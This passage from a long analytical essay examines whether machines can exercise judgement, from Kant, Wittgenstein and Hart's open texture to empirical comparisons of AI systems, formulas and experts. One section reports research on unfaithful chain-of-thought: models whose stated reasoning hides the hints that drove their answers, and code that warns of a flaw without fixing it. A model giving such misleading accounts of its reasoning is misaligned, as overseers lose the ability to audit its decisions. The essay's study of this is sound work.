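2. A second rule may explain how to recognise such cases, but someone must then recognise when the second rule applies, and so on.
3. People do manage to use rules, so the series must end.
4. It can end only where someone applies a rule without a further rule for guidance.

Suppose the benefits office has a rule that excuses claimants who could not reasonably have kept an appointment. A second rule might accept illness as a reason, and a third might define illness as a condition that prevents travel. An official would still have to decide whether a panic attack on the way to the bus stop prevented travel. More definitions would help with that case but raise new questions about others.

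Kant inferred that people can improve their judgement by practice but cannot get it from instruction. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules and still blunder because they lack natural ability or practice on real cases.

The argument is sound, but it applies to every use of a rule, including adding two and two. A pocket calculator also reaches the end of the series of rules. When someone presses the keys, current flows through its circuits, and this happens without a further rule for applying the rules of addition. So something other than a rule ends the series, and it may be a mechanism.

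Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a later version of the regress in *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher trains a pupil to count up in twos and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as most people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and all his earlier answers fit that rule too.

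The teacher could offer a better interpretation of the order, but an interpretation is only more words, and the pupil could apply those in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People follow a signpost because others have trained them to react to it in a certain way and because using signposts is a settled custom. Wittgenstein wrote that if someone keeps asking him to justify each step, "my reasons will soon give out", and he will simply act. To communicate, people must mostly agree about how words apply to particular cases, as well as about definitions.

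In this version, the series ends in training and shared practice rather than a private talent, so it is less obvious that only people could reach the end.

### Equity and open texture

Lawyers meet the problem when a general law produces a bad result in a particular case. Aristotle explained in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that all law is universal, but that for some matters no universal statement is always correct, so the lawmaker has to settle for what is right in most cases. He attributed the error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker.

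Aristotle's remedy for omissions in the law was *equity*, which means correcting the law as the lawmaker would have done if he had been present and had known about the case. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. Lady Justice Rose's proposal for Danielle Johnson's double payments was a correction of this kind, although she framed it as a new rule that a computer could follow. A new rule can repair each omission once someone has noticed it, but Aristotle claims that there will always be others.

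The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard modern example in 1958, in a passage reproduced in *legal theory*, a web page on his debate with Lon Fuller. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this feature of rules *open texture*, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Principles of interpretation can narrow the doubtful area but cannot remove it, because they use general words that also need interpreting, which is the same regress Kant described.

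Hart argued that even an ideal lawmaker could not write rules that settled everything, "because we are men, not gods", and he gave two reasons. First, nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. Second, and he thought as a result, people's aims are themselves unsettled. The council that banned vehicles from the park had decided that it wanted peace there more than it wanted cars. It had not decided whether it wanted peace more than it wanted children to enjoy electric toy cars, because the question had not come up.

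The second reason causes more trouble for delegation. Better forecasting might reduce ignorance of fact, but if the council has no view about toy cars, no specification can capture its intent on that point. A computer that rules on the toy car makes a new choice on the council's behalf.

Someone could avoid the choice by fixing the definition in advance, such as by treating anything with wheels and a motor as a vehicle. Hart objected that this settles future questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will involve, and catches cases people would have wanted to exclude. Universal Credit's test of when money arrived was fixed in this way, and Johnson lost out as a result.

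Hart still thought rules work well where one easily recognised feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as in the rule against killing, which has only a few exceptions, all simple to state. Rules also work for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. Where the relevant circumstances vary too much, legislatures use a vague standard such as "reasonable care" or ask a specialist body to write detailed rules for each industry. Someone deciding whether to automate a task could similarly ask how often some further fact would change the right answer.

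According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself, even in core cases. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Johnson's case gives Fuller some support, because the regulation's words clearly covered her early salary and the Court of Appeal still found the lack of an exception irrational. But the same words gave an acceptable result for most claimants, which is enough to make a specification useful if someone can catch the exceptions.

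### From "no complete rules" to "no machine"

A critic who concludes from these arguments that computers cannot exercise judgement must also assume that a computer can do only what rules specify. A computer does execute exact instructions, but those instructions need not be about the subject of the decision. A neural network that recognises vehicles in photographs multiplies and adds numbers, and none of its instructions defines a vehicle. The regress shows that nobody can write a complete rule for the word "vehicle", but this does not rule out arithmetic that sorts vehicles from other things as people do.

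People probably don't use a complete rule either. Hart thought that in a doubtful case, all anyone can do is ask whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the ways that matter. In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert finds significant similarities between this view and prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's psychological research. Prototype theory holds that people classify things by their likeness to typical examples. A system can learn a similar ability from examples, without a written definition.

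Learning from examples also leaves uncertainty about which features matter. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly, or put the hat under the seat. He manages because he already knows much about what adults think important. A learned system may pick the wrong feature, as the game-playing agent did with the coin. It may also pass every test and then depart from the intended rule on new cases, as Wittgenstein's pupil did after 1000.

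So training avoids the regress, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will decide new cases as people would. Testers can investigate how far its decisions in those cases agree with people's.

Logic sets some limits on machines. No program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. But Moor pointed out that this limit seems to apply to people too, and that computers would probably be better at the task than people, though not infallible.

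### Dreyfus and skilled perception

Hubert Dreyfus based his case against AI on what skilled activity is like for the person doing it. On his account, people usually take in even an ambiguous situation as a whole and pick out what matters, without being aware of any long analysis. Moor agreed with this description and illustrated it with the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". Readers see the pun at once, without working through the possible meanings.

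Dreyfus concluded that nobody could program this ability, and in 1972 he judged further significant progress in AI "extremely unlikely". He also cited the field's early failures, but Moor replied that one could make the same point about any young science.

Moor's main reply was that something that looks capricious at one level may be "perfectly lawlike at another". A person who sees a joke follows no rule that he could state, but a computer may still be able to carry out the unconscious processes underneath. Moor acknowledged that this shows only a possibility. He added the example of DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It matched the best human experts on certain families of molecules but was a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

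Dreyfus's forecast has not held up. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist sceptical about machine understanding, lists gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex programs and fluent conversation among AI's achievements. But the systems that succeeded mostly learned from data, whereas Dreyfus was attacking programs built from explicit rules. He was largely right that people could not write down the rules of skilled perception, but wrong to infer that computers could not acquire the skill some other way.

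### Obedience, reckoning and judgement

People do not admire strict obedience in each other. In his 1985 paper, Smith imagined a soldier going to war with instructions to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and do his country honour. He has to interpret these instructions in situations that nobody foresaw. If he murders civilians because he was ordered to, he can face a court martial, so blind obedience is a "punishable weakness". We use "correct" for particular actions and "reliable" for people, and in everyday speech being reliable includes having experience and good judgement.

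Smith thought the limits he described also apply to people, because all reasoning relies on a simplified picture of the world. A plan that gave a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should therefore worry us for much the same reasons as one that gave the decision to a machine. He did not claim that a responsible computer was impossible in principle, but he thought the AI of 1985 was about as far from one "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon".

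Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgement*. A reckoning system manipulates representations, often brilliantly, but does not understand what they are about and cannot hold them to the standard of how the world is. Smith used "judgement" to mean thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Someone with judgement knows that their picture of the world can be wrong, corrects it when it is, and cares whether it is right.

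Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. A trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick its user had in mind. A summary of one of his talks, published by the Santa Fe Institute, says that nothing in AI "even approaches what is required to build a system capable of judgment".

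Language models have made the distinction harder to apply. A model can explain the trick with the USB stick, and an agent with suitable access could record the stick's serial number and check it before copying. Mitchell still thinks Smith was right. She argues that language models depend on people who have already divided the world into objects and written about them, so the models are "handed the world on a silver platter". She also argues that they have no self for which anything is at stake. Her first point is true, but people also learn most of their concepts from others, and this dependence does not show that the models lack judgement.

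Mitchell adds that AI cannot yet deal reliably with "everything else", the part of the world that its training did not cover. Measurements could test this claim about performance, but she offers none. AI agents have already handled a lot of material that nobody prepared for them, including the unmodified code of the Signal messaging service, though their reliability varies with the task.

A more direct reply to Smith is that a claimant needs the right decision and may not mind whether the decision-maker cares. Many officials decide routine cases without much commitment to the world as such. But caring can affect results. The people who assessed the alarm from Thule had good reason to care whether the missiles were real, and they looked beyond the radar report. If commitment matters to competence, systems without it should do worse on strange cases where the official data are misleading, and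 testers can check this with such cases. If they do no worse, Smith's distinction may still matter for responsibility, but it gives no reason to expect bad decisions.

### Moor's standards of competence

In 1979, Moor had proposed treating computers' competence as an empirical matter. He held that in most areas nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. He also held that a computer need not reach its decisions as people do, and that one that surpassed human experts would very likely work differently from them.

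The evidence he wanted depended on the kind of decision. Under clear standards, where everyone can tell whether a decision was right, the record of decisions matters most. If a gambler routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how, and good explanations hardly make up for repeated losses. Under fuzzy standards, people can dispute the record itself, so the justifications matter more. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, but a colleague can read the reasons for each grade and see whether they are sensible.

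Most real decisions lie somewhere between. Moor's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, so its record could not be completely clear. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, but that figure is hard to interpret without measuring how often the same experts would have accepted each other's recommendations. However, a doctor could ask MYCIN why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and could check the answer without knowing the program's overall record.

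MYCIN's explanations were good evidence because the rules it displayed were the ones it had applied. If one of those rules was medically wrong, the doctor had found a defect that would affect other patients too.

A language model can produce a much more fluent justification than MYCIN could, but the justification is less closely tied to the decision. The model generates it as text, and nothing in the model's design ensures that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the decision. Moor's account gives justifications two uses that nobody had to separate with MYCIN. A justification can be an argument for the decision, which a reader can assess on its merits whoever wrote it, as with a mathematical proof. It can also be evidence of how the system will decide the next case, but only if the stated reasons are the real ones.

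### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that such reasoning can persuade readers without being faithful. This is most dangerous in sensitive uses, where people have to audit the reasons as well as the results. The paper suggests testing a statement in the reasoning by replacing it with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, that statement was not a reason for the answer.

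In a common experiment, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, trained to work through problems in writing, acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. A supervisor who read only the reasoning in such cases would usually miss what had changed the answer.

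*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model may keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on its answer, which they call "performative" reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared what models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same question. Their reasoning was still 96% as similar as when they reached the same answer, and only the final explanation of what had decided the matter changed. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

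That result does not necessarily mean that a model's written reasoning conceals anything, since two judges can openly describe the evidence in almost the same words, weigh it differently and reach opposite verdicts. But a reader who approves of the first nine paragraphs of a model's reasoning has learned little about which way it will decide.

Other results are more favourable. Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though that study used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. Faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single percentage applies to AI in general. Planted hints are also artificial, and a model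 can often answer the test questions without much written work.

This pattern is awkward for Moor's account. A long calculation depends on its written steps, but it usually has a clear standard, so testers can check the answer. The standard for whether a claimant had a good excuse is fuzzy, so testers need the justification, but a capable model may be able to decide without writing anything down. Moor's account relies most on a model's stated reasons in decisions like this, where they may be least dependable. The studies do not test this directly, and a complicated case might well need written reasoning.

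Testers can check a model's stated reasons by experiment. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factors a model cited as decisive and observing whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model refuses to excuse a missed appointment and cites the lack of a doctor's note, for example, the tester adds a note and runs the case again. If the model still refuses, the missing note did not decide the case.

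If an office ran this check on 300 randomly chosen refusals and found no mismatch, it could claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that at most about 1% of such refusals would fail. An office could feasibly check that many, and it wouldn't need agreement about which claimants deserved to be excused.

The check works only for factors the model mentions. If the claimant's postcode also influenced the refusal, adding a doctor's note may reverse the decision without revealing the postcode's influence. To find it, a tester has to suspect the postcode and vary it separately. *Lie to Me* reports research in which models could appear faithful and still leave out key factors. MYCIN's examiners could read all of its rules, but nobody can list everything that might influence a language model.

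*Position* also proposes using such checks in training to make models' reasoning more faithful. This is more promising than penalising what a model writes, which backfired in Google's training run. But testers would still need to keep some checks out of training.

Moor treated a computer's internal workings as a third kind of evidence, useful mainly when the computer could not justify its decisions. With language models, that evidence is useful even when the justification is excellent. An official who checks the facts in a good justification can still establish that a particular refusal was reasonable. But the office needs the model's record on varied cases, including pairs that differ in a single detail, to learn how the model will treat the next claimant.

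## How machine judgement compares with human judgement

Officials who decide whether claimants had a good excuse also make mistakes, and nobody can list everything that influences them either. An office choosing between its staff and a computer therefore needs to know which does the task better. Psychologists made such comparisons long before computers could read claimants' letters.

### Formulas against experts

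In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The studies compared how well trained people and formulas forecast outcomes such as students' grades or whether a prisoner would break parole. Most of the formulas were simple, and some just added up a few scores. In nearly every study the formula did at least as well as the trained people.

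Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest they did about equally well, which favours the formula because it costs almost nothing to run. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than novices did, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

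Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes nearly every week. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

Experts sometimes know a decisive fact that a formula omits, such as that a person predicted to go to the cinema has just broken a leg. Defenders of formulas reply that such facts are rare, easy to verify and almost certain to change the outcome, whereas most of the reasons experts give for overruling a formula are much weaker. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, reported that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make its predictions worse on balance. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000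 yes-or-no cases. An expert correctly overrules it in ten broken-leg cases, but also overrules it in 50 ordinary cases, where it is right 80% of the time. The expert corrects 20 errors, ten in each group, and introduces 40, so the number of correct predictions falls to 780. Overruling helps only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases they change.

This reply is convincing for averages, but less so where a rare case can do great harm. The moon over Greenland and Danielle Johnson's early pay day were both what Meehl called broken legs, unusual facts that a formula doesn't take into account. Anyone could have verified Johnson's pay day from a payslip. A language model may handle such cases better than a formula because it can read about the unusual fact in a letter, but it may also find too many exceptions, as experts do.

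The studies also relied on people to decide what to predict and which facts to record. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) conclude from this research that expertise is most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures. They also cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts' intuition is sound when their field has regular patterns and they have had long practice with feedback. An official who never learns whether an excuse was true gets little of that feedback.

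### How much people disagree

One large advantage of formulas is that they give the same answer to the same case every time. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) reports that experienced radiologists contradicted themselves 20% of the time when they saw the same chest X-ray twice. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' past judgements and found that the formula usually predicted better than the clinician it was based on. The formula captured the clinician's general policy without the day-to-day variation.

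Different experts disagree even more. Psychiatrists have studied this problem for decades. In trials of the current American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians who assessed the same patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite these figures and ask whether psychiatrists agree any better about AI systems.

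In one study, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages from people with mental-health problems. Three certified psychiatrists used the same written guide to rate all 360 answers on eight aspects of safety and quality. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures their agreement on each aspect. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers and not from the raters. The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, all below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable agreement.

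The psychiatrists' low ICC partly reflects real disagreement. Their scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the same people were consistently stricter, so the ICC can't be low only because the answers were about equally good and left little real variation to detect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. In interviews, one put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. An average of their scores might match nobody's idea of good care. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the whole profession disagrees, but a typical panel is no larger.

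Averaging several raters' scores can make individual raters appear to agree more than they do. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 288 answers to questions about diabetes without knowing whether a chatbot or a clinician had written them. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.272 for a single rater's overall quality scores and 0.529 for the average of three. For clinical accuracy, a single rater's ICC was only 0.087.

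*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports much higher agreement between experts, from 0.748 to 0.940, but these figures are for the average of five experts. The standard conversion gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. The experts agreed most on diagnosis and least on how to take the medicine. Experts can therefore agree well on some questions, but an office should measure agreement on its own questions before relying on one person's verdict.

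### When the test oracle is a panel

Under fuzzy standards, the test oracle is usually a panel of people like these. Suppose 5% of a panel's yes-or-no verdicts are wrong, and the system under test fails on one case in 10,000. Supporting that failure rate takes 29,956 failure-free cases by the rule of three. The system and the panel will disagree in about 1,500 of those cases. The system will be wrong in about three of the disagreements, and the panel will be wrong in the rest.

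A perfect system would disagree with the panel almost as often, so testers cannot measure a failure rate of 0.01% using verdicts of which 5% are wrong. Even if they knew that the panel's error rate was exactly 5%, they would need roughly 16 million cases to distinguish the difference from chance. They could ask a second panel to review the 1,500 disagreements, which would identify most of the cases where the system was right and the first panel was wrong. But they would still miss every case in which the system and the first panel made the same mistake, and a system trained on similar experts' decisions may share many of their mistakes.

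The work is also expensive. If three experts each spend half an hour on each of the 29,956 cases, they need about 45,000 hours. That may be affordable for a system that will decide millions of cases, but the developers have to repeat the work whenever they retrain the model.

Panels are much better suited to comparisons. If a panel judges an office's officials and the system on the same cases, without knowing who made which decision, its wrong verdicts affect both results. If 5% of verdicts are wrong at random, a real difference of 10 percentage points appears as 9. The comparison becomes unfair if the panel shares the officials' habits, because it will then see their mistakes as correct.

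Clearer standards can improve a panel. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior experts about how they judged AI-written news answers and wrote standards from the interviews. Two other experts applied the standards to the quality of cited sources and agreed at 0.69 and 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 for any scoring that decides whether a system goes into use. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that allowed for chance.

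AI judges are far cheaper than experts, but they are a poor replacement for them as the oracle. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority vote of a panel of models was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five sets of test questions. Even in the half of the verdicts that the paper's method selected as safest, 6% to 24% were wrong. Some of these "errors" were departures from people's preferences, which are a loose standard. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found that extra spaces or blank lines, which should have no effect, could change a model's verdict on otherwise identical text. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model, mostly on ten samples per test, so its exact percentages are unreliable.

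### Business advice

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more thorough comparisons of open-ended judgement. Forty-seven European business experts wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on, such as a staffing decision that has to go through a German works council. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should include. Two experts graded every answer without knowing who had written it. For 33 of the questions, the expert who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded in the same way.

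An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

| Answers by | Solved | Quality, out of 5 | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
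| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

The gap between 92.4% and 56.9% exaggerates the experts' advantage. The experts had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the question's checklist. This filtered out questions that were easy for AI, but not those that were easy for people. On general quality, which depends less on the checklist, Fable 5 scored only 0.19 points below the experts.

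Graders still ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers for 74% of the 33 questions. A fairer test would have had experts answer questions someone else had written, and let the models look things up and ask for missing facts, as a consultant would. The study does not cover the GPT-6 models OpenAI released later in 2026.

The correlations published in EuroExec imply that two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order only about 67% of the time. One expert's direct ranking and quality scores gave the same order for nearly 90% of pairs. Experts agreed more on the checklists than on general quality. An AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more closely than they agreed with each other, but its quality scores were too high for the best models and too low for the worst.

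### Research proposals

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which projects are worth doing before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models share the taste of experienced AI safety researchers. The safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, barely better than tossing a coin, and 68% afterwards for the preferences they felt strongly about. Some of the early disagreement came from misread proposals.

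The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Human researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, as guessing would. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

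Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal addressed it. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on this test even though they were among the best at general agent tasks, so skill at those tasks does not guarantee good taste in research.

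Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that people felt strongly about and whose scores were far apart. This made the labels more reliable but left out the closest calls, so the 77% does not describe how well researchers agree on proposals in general. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could be right to disagree with the researchers without its score showing it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gets around part of this problem by comparing AI proposals with research that people went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature up to 2025. They often chose the same tasks and methods as researchers did in 2026, but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts rated the proposals and the published papers without knowing which was which, and the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which counts against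 the idea that the models had found good directions that people missed. In *rTaste* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, agents proposed small experiments and then tried to choose the best of them, and they were worse at choosing than at proposing.

### Judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that two other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car driven by her friend. Her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life are worth $750,000, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

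The answer depends on which state the court is in. Wyoming courts follow a plain rule and use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a vaguer standard and use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer. These variations produced eight versions of the case.

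GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The judges reached the expected answer 52% of the time (see table).

| Court | State of accident | Expected result | Judges who reached it, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges who reached it, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | No cap | 100% | 75% |
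| South Dakota | Kansas | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Cap | 18% | 33% |

Each version had only about eight judges, so the percentages for individual versions are unreliable, and sympathy had no significant effect overall. But the judges clearly avoided the cap. Only 31% of them applied it, though the expected answer called for it in 46% of their cases. They departed from the expected answer more under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more discretion.

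Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a disfigured woman, and they are not sure that South Dakota's standard requires the answer the experimenters expected. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps like this one. If Posner and Saran are right, some of the 48% were deliberate corrections of the kind Aristotle called equity, and a machine that never makes such corrections would have applied the Universal Credit regulation to Danielle Johnson. However, judges who saw the same facts reached different results, and whatever their motives, a claimant can reasonably complain if her compensation depends on which judge she gets.

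An earlier experiment makes it harder to attribute all the departures to justice. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already decided. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, the students in about 91% of cases and the judges in 40%. Whether a defendant has since expressed regret is generally irrelevant to whether he aided a crime, and none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. People, like language models, can therefore give unfaithful explanations, so an office that distrusts a model's stated reasons should not simply believe its officials' reasons either.

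GPT-5's perfect score comes from a narrow test. The 200 runs were 25 repetitions of each of eight versions of one dispute, so they show that the model is consistent but are weak evidence of how often it would err across a court's whole caseload. Both experiments also supplied the facts, so no one had to decide whether a witness was lying, which takes up much of a trial judge's time. Older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges on the car accident case, so the result depends on using a recent model.

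### Medicine

The strongest medical evidence comes from tasks where a later test shows who was right. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, a program called Transpara first scored each scan for cancer risk, and most scans then went to a single radiologist. Screening with Transpara found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. False alarms were about as common in both groups. The trial supports using the program together with radiologists, but it did not test the program alone.

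*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-controlled comparisons of doctors and machines in conversations with patients. Actors playing patients described 159 invented cases by text message to either a primary-care doctor or AMIE, a Google system built on a 2023 language model. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. Each case had a known diagnosis, so the accuracy result is fairly solid. The ratings are weaker evidence because clinicians agree little about the quality of written answers. The doctors also had to work by text, without examining anyone, which is not how most of them practise.

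### Predicting the wrong thing

A system can predict recorded outcomes better than people can and still be wrong about what matters. One widely used American health program identified patients who needed extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

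Past decisions can distort the records as well. In an invented example, a child-protection office has records of 100 similar families, each with one child. It helped 80 of them, and 10% of those children later came to harm. It left the other 20 alone, and half of those children came to harm. A model trained on these records will estimate the next such family's risk at 18%, because 18 of the 100 children came to harm. That figure is far too low for deciding which families to leave alone, because the risk without help is 50%. Families who benefit most from help can therefore look much safer than they would be without it.

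Testing the model on more of the office's records would not expose the error, because the prediction of 18% would keep matching the recorded outcomes. An expert panel might also miss it if its members took those outcomes as the right answers.

The usual fix is to train the model only on families who received no help. This works if some families of every relevant kind received no help, and if the records contain everything that affected both the office's decision and the outcome. If officials helped a family because of something they saw on a visit but didn't record, the estimate will still be wrong.

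Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, examined whether language models make this repair when asked to write the prediction program. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra. They described the task and the data to the models but gave no hint about the problem. The table shows how often the programs estimated the risk without intervention, the figure needed for the decision.

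| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the request stated what to estimate, what to assume and which method to use, 99% to 100% of the programs did it correctly. The newer models nearly always succeeded with just a simple description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes. They were able to correct for this problem but often did not do so unprompted. In 57% of their child-welfare answers, the explanation included a warning about the problem, but the program did not correct it. A reader who saw the warning might assume that the program had corrected it.

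People may not catch the omission. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's preference in 86% of choices about how to do an analysis, although the experimenters had picked those preferences at random. The share was 92% for the choice of what to measure.

### What the results support for different tasks

There is good reason to let a formula or a learned system make repeated predictions with recorded outcomes, such as relapse or reoffending, provided someone has checked that it predicts the right outcome. Staff should be able to overrule it because of a specific fact they can verify, and their office should track how often overruling it turns out to be right. The forecast alone does not settle whether, for example, a 30% risk of reoffending justifies keeping someone in prison.

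Recent models also seem good at applying a settled rule to facts someone else has established. They did this more consistently than the judges in the two experiments, but the evidence covers very few cases. If a rule sometimes gives a result its makers would have rejected, a model that applies it consistently will repeat the error for everyone affected, so the office needs a way to refer such cases to a person.

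The best models can give open-ended advice that experts rate nearly as highly as their own, but with more omissions. That is good enough for a draft if someone who knows the field has time to check it. EuroExec's graders took about 50 minutes per answer, which would use up much of the time saved on a short task. The evidence for letting models choose research directions by themselves is much weaker.

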